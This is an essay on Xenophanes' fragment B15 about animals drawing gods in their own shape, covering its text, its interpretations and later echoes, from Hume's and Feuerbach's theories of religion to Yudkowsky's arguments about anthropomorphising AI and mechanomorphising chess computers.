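# Xenophanes' Oxen and Horses, and the Anthropomorphizing of Minds

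## What did Xenophanes say about oxen, horses and gods?

Xenophanes of Colophon was a Greek poet of the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE who criticised the way people imagined their gods. In his best-known lines, he says that if oxen, horses and lions had hands, they would draw gods shaped like themselves. The habit he criticised is now called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human form, feelings or motives to something that is not human. His books are lost, but about 45 fragments survive, mostly as quotations in the work of later authors. Scholars cite them by their numbers in the standard edition of Hermann Diels and Walther Kranz, where the lines about the oxen are B15.

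Xenophanes came from Colophon in Ionia, on what is now the west coast of Turkey. *A Presocratics Reader* puts his birth around 570 BCE and his departure soon after the Medes took the city in 546 or 545. In B8 he counts sixty-seven years of tossing about Greece, starting from the age of twenty-five, which makes him ninety-two when he wrote the line. He spent some of those years in Greek towns in Sicily and southern Italy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* describes him as a travelling rhapsode, a performer of epic verse. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports that he recited his own poems and wrote verses attacking Homer and Hesiod, the poets from whom Greeks took many of their stories about the gods. In an incomplete line (B10), Xenophanes remarks that everyone has learned from Homer since the beginning. People have long disagreed about whether he was a philosopher.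 Aristotle thought him too naive to discuss in detail, and *A Systematic Xenophanes* (2013) quotes the modern scholar Harold Cherniss for the view that he entered the history of philosophy "by mistake".

### The lines themselves

B15 is a single conditional sentence in five lines of hexameter, the metre of Homer. Xenophanes says that if oxen, horses or lions had hands to draw with and to make the things that men make, "horses would draw pictures of gods like horses, and oxen of gods like oxen" (Freeman, *Ancilla to the Pre-Socratic Philosophers*, 1948). The animals would also make their gods' bodies with the same build as their own. The verb there is "make", so Xenophanes may have statues in mind as well as pictures. He includes lions in the condition but doesn't specify what they would draw.

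All of this is counterfactual, and the claim is fairly narrow. Xenophanes does not claim that oxen have gods or think about them. He says what they would draw if they could draw. He also leaves a step for the listener to fill in, because an artist can paint a god in a certain shape out of convention, without believing that the god has it. The lines tell against a belief only if the picture shows what the painter believes. For that the listener has to look to other verses, above all B14, where Xenophanes speaks of what mortals suppose. (Whether the comparison tells against the gods themselves is a further question.)

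The animals in the first line differ between translations. Arthur Fairbanks's *The First Philosophers of Greece* (1898) has only cattle and lions, while *A Presocratics Reader* starts with horses, because modern editors added the horses to that line. In the 1903 edition of *Die Fragmente der Vorsokratiker*, Hermann Diels prints the Greek word for horses inside the brackets that mark an editor's supplement, but his German translation on the same page omits the brackets. Many later translators omit them too, though Freeman keeps them.

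Diels added "and horses" to complete the metre. A hexameter has six feet, but the line as Eusebius, a fourth-century bishop, copied it has five. Diels assumed that the quotation starts at the beginning of a line, so he needed one more foot. Edwards (1991), in *Xenophanes Christianus?*, suspects that no addition is necessary, since the words can be read as part of a hexameter whose opening is missing. Another version of the text, which Edwards prints from Otto Stählin's edition, fills the line with a couple of small particles instead. The meaning of the sentence does support Diels, because its second half describes horses drawing, and it is odd for them to appear there without an earlier mention.

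Other parts of the text are also uncertain. Theodoret, a fifth-century bishop, has elephants where the other sources have lions. The manuscripts put the line about horses drawing horses third, and Fairbanks follows an earlier editor in moving it to the end. The word "each", which many translators include in the last clause, is also a conjecture. None of this changes the point, which would work with any animal that has a shape of its own, but the version of the first line with three animals is partly Diels's wording.

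### How the lines survived

The earliest author to quote B15 is Clement of Alexandria, a Christian who wrote in the late second century CE, some seven centuries after Xenophanes. He quotes it in his *Stromata* (*Miscellanies*, 5.110), in a chapter of pagan testimonies supporting Christian teaching. Clement introduces Xenophanes as teaching that God is one and incorporeal. He then quotes a couplet about one greatest god (B23), adds B14 with the words "and again", and introduces B15 in the same way. "Incorporeal" is Clement's own interpretation. In the couplet, Xenophanes denies only that the god resembles mortals in body, so the god could still have a body of some other kind.

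Clement's purpose was polemical. Edwards explains that a Christian who quoted an old Greek author to pagans wanted to show them that the best of the Greeks had anticipated what they most disliked in Christianity. Contempt for idols was one of the things they disliked most. A respected poet's claim that cattle would make gods that looked like cattle was useful to anyone arguing that statues of the gods were human inventions, and Clement didn't need to report the context of the lines to use them this way.

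Edwards goes further and argues that these quotations are probably not genuine. In Clement's book they come just before a long series of passages on the unity of God, attributed to famous dramatists and philosophers. Some of these passages are certainly forged, and Clement seems to have taken the series from a Jewish or Christian anthology. Edwards also lists three features that look wrong for a poet of the sixth century BCE. The first line of B14 is in iambic trimeter, a different metre from the next line. The phrase "one god" in B23 has no parallel in the earliest Greek philosophers, but later forgers were very fond of it. The verses also seem to condemn images of the gods, though Edwards can find no one else in that period who objected to images for claiming to show what gods look like.

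This case is weaker against B15 than against its neighbours. B15 is in hexameters throughout and does not contain the phrase "one god", so only one of the three features, the hostility to images, applies to it. Even that depends on reading the lines as an attack on art, and the drawing may be just a vivid way to describe how worshippers imagine gods. The mixed metre of B14 is not decisive either, because the *Margites*, an early comic poem that Greeks attributed to Homer, mixes the same two metres, and Diogenes Laertius credits Xenophanes with iambic verse. Lesher (2024), in *Assertion and Argument in Xenophanes*, treats the lines as authentic without raising the question, which seems the reasonable default. But the evidence is thinner than the lines' fame suggests, since the later witnesses, Eusebius and Theodoret, appear to depend on Clement, who was himself arguing a case.

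### The other fragments about the gods

Four more fragments belong beside B15. The references are those in *A Presocratics Reader*.

| Fragment | What Xenophanes says | Where it survives |
|---|---|---|
| B11 | Homer and Hesiod ascribe to the gods whatever is shameful among men: theft, adultery, deceit | Sextus Empiricus, *Against the Mathematicians* 9.193 |
| B12 | The poets sang of many lawless acts by the gods, with the same list | Sextus Empiricus, *Against the Mathematicians* 1.289 |
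| B14 | Mortals suppose that gods have a birth, clothes, a voice and a body | Clement, *Miscellanies* 5.109 |
| B16 | Ethiopian gods are snub-nosed and black; Thracian gods have blue (or grey) eyes and red hair | Clement, *Miscellanies* 7.22 |

B11 and B12 criticize Homer and Hesiod by name for the conduct they attribute to the gods. Both fragments come from Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical philosopher with no Christian cause to serve, and Edwards accepts his quotations. The criticism would therefore stand even if every verse in Clement were forged. Xenophanes never explains in the surviving lines why gods could not steal or commit adultery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry infers that he thought scandalous behaviour would not fit with the goodness or perfection that a divine being must have. It bases this on B1, a poem about a drinking party in which he tells the guests to hold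 the gods in high regard.

In B14 Xenophanes criticizes mortals in general, not just two poets, and addresses what they believe the gods are, not just what the gods do. He had a separate objection to the belief that the gods are born. Aristotle reports him as saying that this is as impious as saying they die, because either way there is a time when the gods do not exist. Clothes, voice and body are more obviously human than birth, and he discusses the body in B15.

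B16 uses real peoples as examples. The Thracians lived north of the Aegean, and "Ethiopians" was the Greek name for dark-skinned peoples south of Egypt. Harland, in *Ethiopians and Thracians*, counts the lines among the earliest Greek remarks on the distinct physical features of particular peoples. The gods of the Thracians and Ethiopians differ in the same way as their worshippers, but all are human in shape. In B15, Xenophanes varies the species of the worshipper, which he has to imagine because no traveller could observe it.

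The wording of B16 needs even more caution than that of B15. Clement gives it half in prose, in a sentence about how each people depicts its gods, and Diels had to add several words, including the verb "say", to make two lines of verse. The familiar translation, in which Ethiopians *say* that their gods are black, is therefore about professed belief, while Clement connects the remark with pictures. Clement then writes that peoples also shape the souls of their gods after their own, so that barbarians make them savage and Greeks make them milder but still subject to passion. That extension from bodies to minds appears to be Clement's own. B15 is about bodies only, and the fragments that deal with human behaviour in the gods are B11 and B12.

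It is unclear whether Xenophanes was joking. Ancient writers called some of his poems *silloi*, or satires, and Diels placed B10 to B16 under that title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry also describes B15 as probably satirical, but Harland warns that the evidence for ridicule is less clear than the tradition assumes. The image of cattle making pictures is funny, at least to modern readers, but the lines contain no open insult and can be read equally well as a plain observation.

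### Two common mistakes

People often quote B16 and B15 as one continuous passage. Pearse, in *Hunting the wild quote*, traced one such quotation from a blog to Wikipedia, and from there to Diels's edition, where the two are separate fragments. A reader commenting on Pearse's post noted an earlier example, Karl Popper's essay *Back to the Presocratics*, first published in 1958, which puts B16 directly before B15. Bertrand Russell's *History of Western Philosophy* (1945) puts B15, on the animals, before B16, on the Ethiopians. Clement quotes the fragments for different purposes in separate books of the *Miscellanies*, B15 in the fifth and B16 in the seventh.

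B15 begins with the word "but", so something came before it. The lines about the Ethiopians and Thracians (B16) would fit well enough, but so would other verses, and Clement himself puts B14 there. The order matters because, with B16 first, Xenophanes seems to generalise from observed peoples to imaginary animals. He may have argued that way, but the surviving text of B15 does not show it.

The same blog article's other mistake was to credit Xenophanes with coining the term "anthropomorphism". The noun is a modern formation from the Greek words for "human being" and "form", and no surviving fragment contains it. He talks more plainly about voice, clothing and *demas*, an ordinary poetic word for bodily build. He was also criticizing a broader fault than the modern term covers, since a horse that drew horse-shaped gods would not be making them human.

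### The lion and the statue

A fable attributed to Aesop uses the same device. A man and a lion are walking together and arguing about which is superior. The man points to a statue of a man overpowering a lion. The lion replies that if lions could sculpt, they would show themselves winning. Francisco Rodríguez Adrados, a historian of the ancient fable, cites Xenophanes' lines as a parallel. In both, the animals lack the means to make art, and the artwork is treated as evidence about its maker. Adrados traces the fable to a collection of the Hellenistic period, well after Xenophanes' death, so the parallel does not settle whether either story influenced the other.

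The man in the fable is boasting, and the lion accuses him of using evidence that his own side produced. Xenophanes mentions no such motive for his horses and oxen, which are not competing with anyone and gain nothing by drawing gods like themselves. What the statue shows can also be checked against real fights between men and lions. In a late Latin version by Ademar of Chabannes, the lion takes the man to an amphitheatre to see what happens when they meet. The horses and oxen, however, have no god at hand to compare with their drawings.

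## Does the fragment prove that the gods are not like us?

In B15, Xenophanes says what horses and oxen would draw but states no conclusion. Readers usually infer that the gods do not look like horses, oxen or people, but it is not obvious how this follows. In *Gods As We See Them*, a post on the philosophy blog Dissoi Blogoi, Pakaluk (2008) asks what argument leads from the animals' drawings to any claim about the gods.

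The fragment can be read as making at least three different arguments. Each can weaken the case for human-shaped gods, but none proves that the gods are unlike us without a further premise about what a god must be. Xenophanes supplies that premise in other fragments.

### The argument from conflict

Richard McKirahan, a historian of ancient philosophy, combines B15 with B16, the lines on the Ethiopians and Thracians. Pakaluk quotes his version in *Gods As We See Them, part II* (2008). It runs roughly as follows:

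1. Each people portrays the gods with its own distinctive features.
2. A god cannot have the distinctive features of every people at once.
3. There is no reason to prefer one people's portrait to another's.
4. So there is no reason to accept any of them.

Lesher's *Xenophanes of Colophon* points out that B16 mentions noses and skin for the Ethiopians but eyes and hair for the Thracians, so strictly speaking the two peoples' beliefs about their gods are consistent. A black, snub-nosed god with blue eyes and red hair would fit both descriptions. The beliefs conflict only if each people also gives its gods the rest of its own appearance, which is presumably what Xenophanes had in mind.

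Pakaluk objects to the claim that no portrait is better founded than another. A Greek audience would have found it absurd to say that an ox's opinion of the gods is as good as a man's. It would also have resisted the idea that all peoples are equal, probably more strongly than any conclusion about the gods. Pakaluk suspects that modern scholars find the argument in Xenophanes because they already believe in the equality of cultures.

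This is a fair objection to B15 taken alone, but it proves less than Pakaluk thinks. As an anonymous reader of the second post replied, some ancient writers liked arguments from disagreement without being egalitarians. The reader cites Herodotus (3.38), who tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead fathers, what would persuade them to burn the bodies instead. Both groups were horrified, and Herodotus concludes that every people thinks its own customs best.

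The argument also needs only a weaker kind of equality than Pakaluk supposes. Greeks may be wiser than Thracians in most things and still be no better placed to know what a god looks like, if neither has seen one. The obvious Greek answer is that the Muses had informed the poets, but in B18 Xenophanes denies that the gods revealed all things to mortals from the beginning. Tor (2017), in *Xenophanes on Divine Disclosure and Mortal Inquiry*, argues that B18 leaves room for the gods to help mortals form beliefs in some other way, but agrees that Xenophanes rejected poetic inspiration. With B18 added, the argument from conflict works for human peoples, though oxen remain an odd example to use for it.

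### The genetic argument

A genetic argument judges a belief by how people came to hold it. The same anonymous reader proposed one as the more obvious interpretation, and *Xenophanes of Colophon* likewise treats B15 and B16 as a genetic explanation of how believers picture the divine. In steps:

1. Peoples give their gods the features that they themselves have, including those in which they differ from other peoples.
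2. Horses and oxen would do the same if they could draw.
3. The best explanation is projection: the painters form their idea of the gods from their own traits and not from evidence about gods.
4. So the pictures give no reason to believe that the gods look like that.

This fits B15 much better. Xenophanes changes the painter, leaves the gods as they are, and expects the picture to change with the painter. The argument does not require oxen to be our equals or good judges of divine matters.

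The premises are still open to question. The Egyptians gave many of their gods the heads of animals, and Xenophanes probably knew this, since *A Systematic Xenophanes* mentions an ancient report of his remarks on Egyptian religious practices. So the first premise describes a tendency with large exceptions. The second is a supposition no one can test, and a Greek who believed that men resemble the gods could say that the oxen would be mistaken.

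Pakaluk offers a rival explanation of the pictures, suggesting that people give the gods the features they find beautiful, and that Ethiopians admire black skin and snub noses. A commenter answered that B15 mentions only the likeness between painter and god, not beauty. Likeness also explains the gods' thefts and adulteries in Homer, but admiration doesn't, because people condemn that conduct in each other.

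### The argument from ridicule

On a common reading, Xenophanes is making fun of his audience. Put as an argument, the joke would go like this:

1. A god in the shape of an ox is absurd.
2. People arrive at human-shaped gods in the same way that oxen would arrive at ox-shaped ones.
3. So a human-shaped god is absurd too.

The fragment does not prove that the gods are unlike us, since a bad method can produce a correct answer as well as an absurd one. A Greek could also say that the human form is nobler than an ox's and therefore suits a god. Nor would he have thought it silly for a god to have particular bodily features. *Xenophanes of Colophon* notes that early Greek poetry is full of such gods, including grey-eyed Athena and dark-haired Poseidon. Ridicule may usefully persuade a listener to look at familiar gods as a foreigner would, but the reasons for giving them up have to come from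 elsewhere.

### Undercutting and refuting

The genetic argument is the best of the three. It removes the support for the belief in human-shaped gods but does not show that the belief is false.

A calculation makes the difference clear. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the gods are horse-like, and then sees a horse's drawing of a horse-shaped god. Suppose also that horses would draw such gods with probability 0.95 if the gods were horse-like, and with the same probability if they were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the gods are horse-like, given the drawing, is:

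(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.95 = 0.10

The drawing doesn't change the 10% probability, and neither would a thousand more, as long as horses draw this way whatever the gods are like.

Suppose that the viewer had first taken the horses for eyewitnesses, who would draw horse-shaped gods with probability 0.95 if the gods were horse-like and 0.05 if they were not. The same drawing would then have raised the viewer's probability that the gods are horse-like from 10% to about 68%. On learning how horses really draw, the viewer should go back to 10%. Dropping to zero would be a mistake, because the horses' habits are not evidence against horse-like gods.

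Philosophers call that mistake the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief as false because people came to hold it for reasons unconnected with its truth. According to *Xenophanes of Colophon*, there is no need to accuse Xenophanes of it. In B34 he allows that a man might happen to say what is true without knowing it. He therefore recognized that a guess can be right by luck, and a people could have guessed right about its gods in this way.

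The argument from conflict proves slightly more. If ten peoples hold ten incompatible pictures of the same gods, at least nine of the pictures are wrong. But one may be right, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### What if every people is right?

A polytheist can avoid the conflict by supposing that there are black gods, red-haired gods, horse gods and ox gods, and that each kind of worshipper correctly draws its own.

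In a comment on *Gods As We See Them*, James Warren, a scholar of ancient philosophy, identified the premise that rules this out. Xenophanes must assume that there is one set of gods, which Ethiopians and Thracians are both trying to depict. He never states this in the surviving lines. (The words "their gods" in B16 seem to favour the polytheist, but the editor supplied them.) But the assumption would have been natural for a Greek. Herodotus sailed to Tyre in Phoenicia to see a temple of Heracles, and took the Phoenician god there to be the Heracles whom Greeks knew.

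The polytheist could consistently reject the assumption, but the genetic argument doesn't depend on it. If horses would draw horse gods whether or not any existed, their drawings are no evidence for horse gods. By the same reasoning, a people's depictions of its gods are no evidence for those gods, so a polytheist who accepts every people's gods needs some other reason to believe in so many beings.

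### Does Xenophanes escape his own criticism?

Warren's comment includes another missing premise, that gods are superior to humans. Xenophanes needs it to get from having no reason to think the gods are like us to concluding that they are not, and the fragments about his own god rely on it. B23 describes one god, greatest among gods and men, who is unlike mortals in both body and thought. In B24 the whole of this god sees, thinks and hears. In B25 he shakes all things without effort by the thought of his mind, and in B26 he stays in one place because moving about would not be fitting for him.

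The lines contain almost no connecting words such as "because" or "therefore", but Lesher reconstructs them as a deduction from the word "greatest", which in Homer and Hesiod usually means greatest in honour or power. A being with the greatest power could not have a body and mind like a mortal's. It would be aware of everything, so it could not depend on eyes and ears, which take in only some things. It would also act at a distance without moving. Homer's Zeus has to nod his head to shake Olympus, whereas Xenophanes' god shakes everything just by thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, however, calls it unclear how far Xenophanes himself saw these connections.

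Scholars also disagree about where Xenophanes' reasoning about god starts. Feser (2026), in *Xenophanes and natural theology*, compares two accounts. Lloyd Gerson thinks Xenophanes argued from the world to its first cause, reasoning that whatever explains all motion cannot itself be in motion. Werner Jaeger thinks he asked what it is fitting to say of a god. The surviving text favours Jaeger, since B26 contains the word "seemly" and no fragment contains an argument from the world to a cause.

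If this deduction works, it refutes the popular picture of the gods, and Xenophanes doesn't need the oxen. But people also see, hear, think and have power, so a critic could say that Xenophanes has drawn his god from human traits too, only with the limits removed.

*Xenophanes of Colophon* defends Xenophanes by arguing that he objected to thinking of the gods as *like* ourselves. He can use the same word for a man and a god as long as he doesn't mean that they are significantly alike. This defense works well for the body, where B24 replaces separate organs with a god who perceives as a whole, but less well for the mind. If the god's thinking has nothing in common with human thinking, it is hard to see what we learn by calling it thinking, and if it has something in common, the god is like us in that respect. Tor observes that Xenophanes holds both that the god's mind is unlike ours and that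 it is superior to ours in knowledge. This comparison seems to require that both minds do the same thing, one better than the other.

Horses also see and hear, so a horse that could reason about gods might well accept Xenophanes' claim in B24 that god sees and hears, but its agreement would not make the claim true. Human and horse painters would agree on those traits because they all have them, so replacing a man with a horse can't expose a projection that both share.

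Xenophanes was aware that he might be wrong. In B34 he says that no man has known or will know the clear truth "about such things as I say about the gods and all things", which include his own theology. He adds that even someone who happened to say what is true would not know it, and that people have only opinion. The word for "clear", *saphes*, usually applied to what a person could confirm at first hand, and Lesher takes the point to be that no mortal has direct experience of the gods or of nature in all places and times.

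This creates a problem that *Xenophanes of Colophon* leaves unresolved. If Xenophanes' account of the greatest god is only an opinion, and everyone is entitled to an opinion, it is difficult to see why Homer and Hesiod deserve a rebuke. He may have become more doubtful as he grew older, but we have no evidence for dating the fragments. A simpler answer is that some opinions can be better than others even if none is certain. In B18 he says that mortals, by searching, find something better in time, and in B35 he asks his listeners to accept what he says as resembling the truth. On that view he can criticise Homer for holding a worse opinion without claiming to have proved his own.

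### Hume and Feuerbach

David Hume revived the genetic argument in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757). He traced belief in gods to hope and fear about the unknown causes of events, together with a universal tendency to think of all beings as like ourselves. The same tendency, he wrote, makes people find faces in the moon and armies in the clouds. Hume offered a psychological explanation for a habit that Xenophanes had only described. Lesher compares B34 with Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, in which the character Philo says, "We have no experience of divine attributes and operations."

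Ludwig Feuerbach went much further in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841). He argued that God's wisdom, love and power are human qualities that people have separated from themselves and worshipped as another being. Like Xenophanes, he used an animal example, saying that a bird's god would have wings because a bird knows nothing higher than flight. As Feser says, Xenophanes would look like a forerunner of Feuerbach if he had stopped at criticism, but he wanted to replace the poets' gods with a better conception of the divine. The genetic argument alone also doesn't establish Feuerbach's conclusion that God is only a projection, for the same reason that the horse's drawing gave no grounds for going below 10%.

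### How people recall stories about God

Psychologists have tested whether people who reject a human-like God in principle still think of God as human-like. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, played university students eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy trapped between rocks in a river begins to pray. God is answering another prayer elsewhere, but soon pushes a rock aside and frees him.

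After each story, the students had to say whether it had included certain pieces of information. Forty-four items across the eight stories concerned plain facts. Another 22 attributed human limits to God, for example that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. None of those 22 was in the stories, so "yes" was always the wrong answer.

On a questionnaire, 94.4% of the students agreed that God knows everything and can do several mental activities at once, and none said that God can be in only one place at a time. In the recall task, they were right on 86.2% of the factual items but only 38.8% of the items about God, which is worse than guessing. Another group answered written questions about God's nature first and scored 47.3%. A third group heard the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer with similar powers, and scored 49.1%.

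These errors might have been failures of memory, so Barrett and Keil gave 81 more students printed copies of the stories to reread without a time limit. The scores below are accuracy on the items about God, or about the character who replaced God, divided by accuracy on the factual items.

| Main character and preparation | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, after an instruction to think of God as radically different from a human | 55.9% |
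| God, with no preparation | 62.2% |
| God, after a survey about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings with God-like powers, with written descriptions to consult | 92.5% |

The students did significantly better with the invented beings than with any other character. The instruction to think of God as radically different had no significant effect. In the final study, 13 students retold four of the stories in their own words, and 26 of the 52 retellings added human limits. Several students wrote that a jet was so loud that God could no longer hear two birds singing.

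Westh (2011) argues in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* that the stories themselves prompt these answers. "Though" suggests that answering one prayer is an obstacle to answering another, and "before long" suggests that God needed time to finish. A competent reader picks up such hints whatever they believe about God. Westh also rejects Barrett's later explanation that people fall back on a simple, human-like God when a task is demanding. He points out that removing the time pressure made little difference, and he proposes repeating the experiment without the hints.

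The criticism weakens the retelling study in particular, since those students worked from the same wording, but it doesn't explain everything. The students who read about the invented beings saw the same hints and made few errors, so readers with a clear alternative at hand can avoid a human-like reading. But they could look up that alternative on paper, while the students who read about God had to rely on what they already believed. The results probably depend on both the stories and the readers, so the 38.8% is not a good estimate of how often people think of God as human-like in ordinary life.

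Barrett's 1998 follow-up with Hindu participants found a similar gap between what they professed and what they recalled, according to Westh. In a review of the research, Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) conclude that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less in their implicit responses. Participants in *Attributes of God* (2016) attributed human psychological properties to God significantly more often than physiological ones. Xenophanes made roughly the same division when he denied his greatest god a mortal's body but left him able to see, hear and think.

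## How is the argument applied to alien and artificial minds?

Xenophanes' lines about oxen and horses concern bodies, but the same reasoning applies to minds. If a horse would give its gods a horse's shape, a person imagining an alien or an AI may give it human feelings and aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, has warned against this since 2001.

Yudkowsky makes the same kind of argument as Xenophanes, but does not name him where a reader would most expect it. Xenophanes is absent from the chapter on anthropomorphism in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) and from *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky comes closest to the subject of the fragments in *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, a post about the spirits that people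 once saw in rivers and trees. It cites Aristotle, Alcmaeon of Croton and the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, but not Xenophanes. So the saying about the oxen should not be attributed to Yudkowsky.

Other writers on AI do name Xenophanes. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) mentions him in passing as a critic of projecting human traits onto gods. Whitney's *How much like us?* (2025) begins with him. Whitney, a philosopher of religion, argues that people now put AIs in the position that gods used to occupy, because they credit both with a superior version of human intelligence. We also can't easily inspect the inner workings of either.

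Whitney then borrows the "uncanny valley" from robotics. Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human, but dislike them when the likeness is close but imperfect. Whitney thinks that ideas of God follow the same curve. A God with no human traits appeals to few people and a moderately human one to many, but the Audians of fourth-century Syria, who believed that God has a human form, were condemned as heretics. However, Homer's gods also had human bodies, and Greeks worshipped them for centuries. The curve also describes which gods or robots people find acceptable, whereas Xenophanes was asking whether people's ideas of the gods were any good.

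### Predicting a mind by imagining its place

Yudkowsky's explanation of projection is more specific than Hume's, and he developed it further with Soares. It goes like this:

1. A person wants to predict what another mind will do, but can't calculate it from the workings of that mind.
2. So the person imagines being in its place, and sees what they would want or do there.
3. Among humans this works fairly well, because human brains are very similar. The only serious intellectual rivals our ancestors met were other humans.
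4. With a different kind of mind, the method still gives an answer, but the answer describes the person doing the imagining.

The answer in step 4 doesn't feel unreliable to the person. Yudkowsky writes that our instincts about minds have "no built-in delimiters", meaning that we still apply them when the other mind isn't human. People also tend to overlook whatever all humans share. For example, Yudkowsky points out that no anthropologist excitedly reports that a new tribe eats food and tells stories. Similarly, a horse that had only met other horses would have trouble noticing that its gods were shaped like horses.

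Technical knowledge may not do much to prevent anthropomorphism. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe it as automatic and unconscious even among experts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. But vocabulary is weak evidence of belief, since a researcher may write that a model "knows" something just because it is shorter than the alternative.

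*Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) gives a more personal example. Hawley, a physicist, had written equation-solving programs for years without thinking of them as learning. Then he watched a small neural network get better at adding binary numbers and felt he had created a tiny agent. He rebuilt its calculations in a spreadsheet, which reduced his enthusiasm, though mostly because the work was tedious. Two years later he showed the program to students and felt the same excitement.

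Yudkowsky's most detailed example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched wants to hit back, so we expect a robot to want the same. Yudkowsky argues that a young AI without evolved instincts might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To decide to retaliate, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, that the two of them are opponents, and that hitting back could change how people treat it in future. Humans don't need to reason this out because they evolved an instinct to retaliate. He likewise thinks a mind is selfish or resents low status only if something has added those traits.

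Yudkowsky argues from a premise that Xenophanes did not have. He holds that an emotion such as anger requires complicated machinery, which doesn't appear without a cause. In *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid* he applies this to rivers. A river contains nothing complex enough to be angry, even if it looks angry when it floods a village. He doesn't think it was stupid to believe in angry rivers before anyone understood brains. The lack of any machinery for anger is a good reason to think an angry river unlikely, whereas the horse's drawing in Xenophanes' argument did not make horse-like gods any less likely than before.

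The premise is less decisive for an AI, which does contain complicated machinery and might pick up human habits from human writing. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in a 2001 footnote, saying that a fairly stupid AI could retrieve "punch back" from what it remembered of human literature.

### Monsters on magazine covers

The example closest to Xenophanes' horse comes from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where bug-eyed monsters carry off beautiful women. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why a giant insect would want to. They suggest that the illustrators would have found a monster lusting after a pine tree absurd, but saw nothing odd in it desiring a woman because they put themselves in its place and found her attractive.

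| | Xenophanes' horse | The magazine cover |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the picture | A horse | A human illustrator |
| What it depicts | A god | An alien |
| What the artist adds | A horse's body | A man's sexual taste |
| What another artist would draw | An ox would draw a god like an ox | An insect would draw humans carrying off attractive insects |

The last entry in the table extends Yudkowsky and Soares's joke that the covers never showed men carrying off scantily clad giant bugs. It works like Xenophanes' switch from horses to oxen. The woman's attractiveness seems like a plain fact about her until we imagine an artist of another species.

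Unlike the horse, which gives its god a horse's body, the illustrator deliberately gives the alien an inhuman body and projects only a human motive onto it. Projection is much harder to see in a motive than in a body, so a reader of the magazine could agree with everything Xenophanes wrote about bodies and still find the cover natural.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing about what the illustrators thought. The covers had to sell magazines to human readers, many of them young men, and an illustrator could have known that insects have no interest in women. The same doubt applies to the horse's drawing. Even if the guess is right, it shows only that the cover isn't evidence about aliens. To conclude that an alien attracted to women is unlikely, we also need the premise that sexual attraction evolved to help animals reproduce with their own kind.

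### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds are unlike ours, which makes anthropomorphizing them harmful. He pictures all possible minds as a large space in which humans occupy one tiny dot, since members of a single species that reproduces sexually can't differ much in design. "AI" refers to nearly everything outside that dot, so two AIs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

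Yudkowsky supports this by counting the possible minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. Each bit can take two values, so there are around 2 to the power of a trillion designs. A claim that *all* these minds do something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* does it has that many chances to be true. He advises against saying that all minds or no minds do a thing, and recommends asking how a particular mind works.

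The count is a good argument against the view that intelligence must bring romantic love or a sense of fairness with it. But it doesn't show which minds people will build, because engineers don't pick designs at random. The blogger segyges makes a related point in *counting arguments and ai*. Autocorrect works because it doesn't check every possible correction at each keystroke, since there are far too many for a phone to check.

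If minds can vary widely, they are also harder to recognise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone can deny that current AI has a human-like mind and still allow that an artificial system might have a very different kind. We usually detect minds by looking for behaviour like our own, which may not work for a mind unlike ours. So the warning against projection doesn't by itself justify concluding that no mind is present.

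### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Soares pair anthropomorphism with an opposite error they call mechanomorphism, assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. When an interviewer asked him in 1989 whether a computer would ever hold the title, he called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought a program would lack the necessary intuition and imagination.

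In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played IBM's computer Deep Blue. In the first game it gave up a pawn for no immediate gain, which Kasparov later described as "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that a computer couldn't judge the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. He lost that game but won the match. He decided that the machine had a weird, inflexible sort of intelligence that would leave him a few more years as champion, but it beat him in 1997.

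Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had no intuition. It scored positions fairly crudely and used most of its computing power to look further ahead. The move looked inspired because a human would have needed inspiration to find it. But if a broken pawn structure will make the opponent lose material several moves later, a deep enough search finds that loss without any concept of pawn structure.

On this account, Kasparov had imagined a human player with the intuition removed, and expected the machine to play as badly as that. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood. They therefore regard mechanomorphism as anthropomorphism with an extra step. Both errors start from the belief that a mind has to work like a human one, which leads the anthropomorphizer to conclude that a working mind is human-like and the mechanomorphizer to conclude that a machine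 can't work because it isn't.

They also speculate that the error comes from an old division in the brain between animals and objects. They cite patients with brain damage who can recognise objects but not animals, and others with the reverse problem. This supports a division in how people recognise things by sight, but it does little to explain Kasparov's opinion of computers. The chess evidence is better, though it partly supports him. Today's strongest programs, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions, and they play worse without the network. So something like intuition helps at chess, even though Deep Blue beat the world champion without it.

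Kasparov's prediction also differs from the horse's drawing in a useful way. He could play the machine and find out that he was wrong.

### The vengeful AI and the obedient AI

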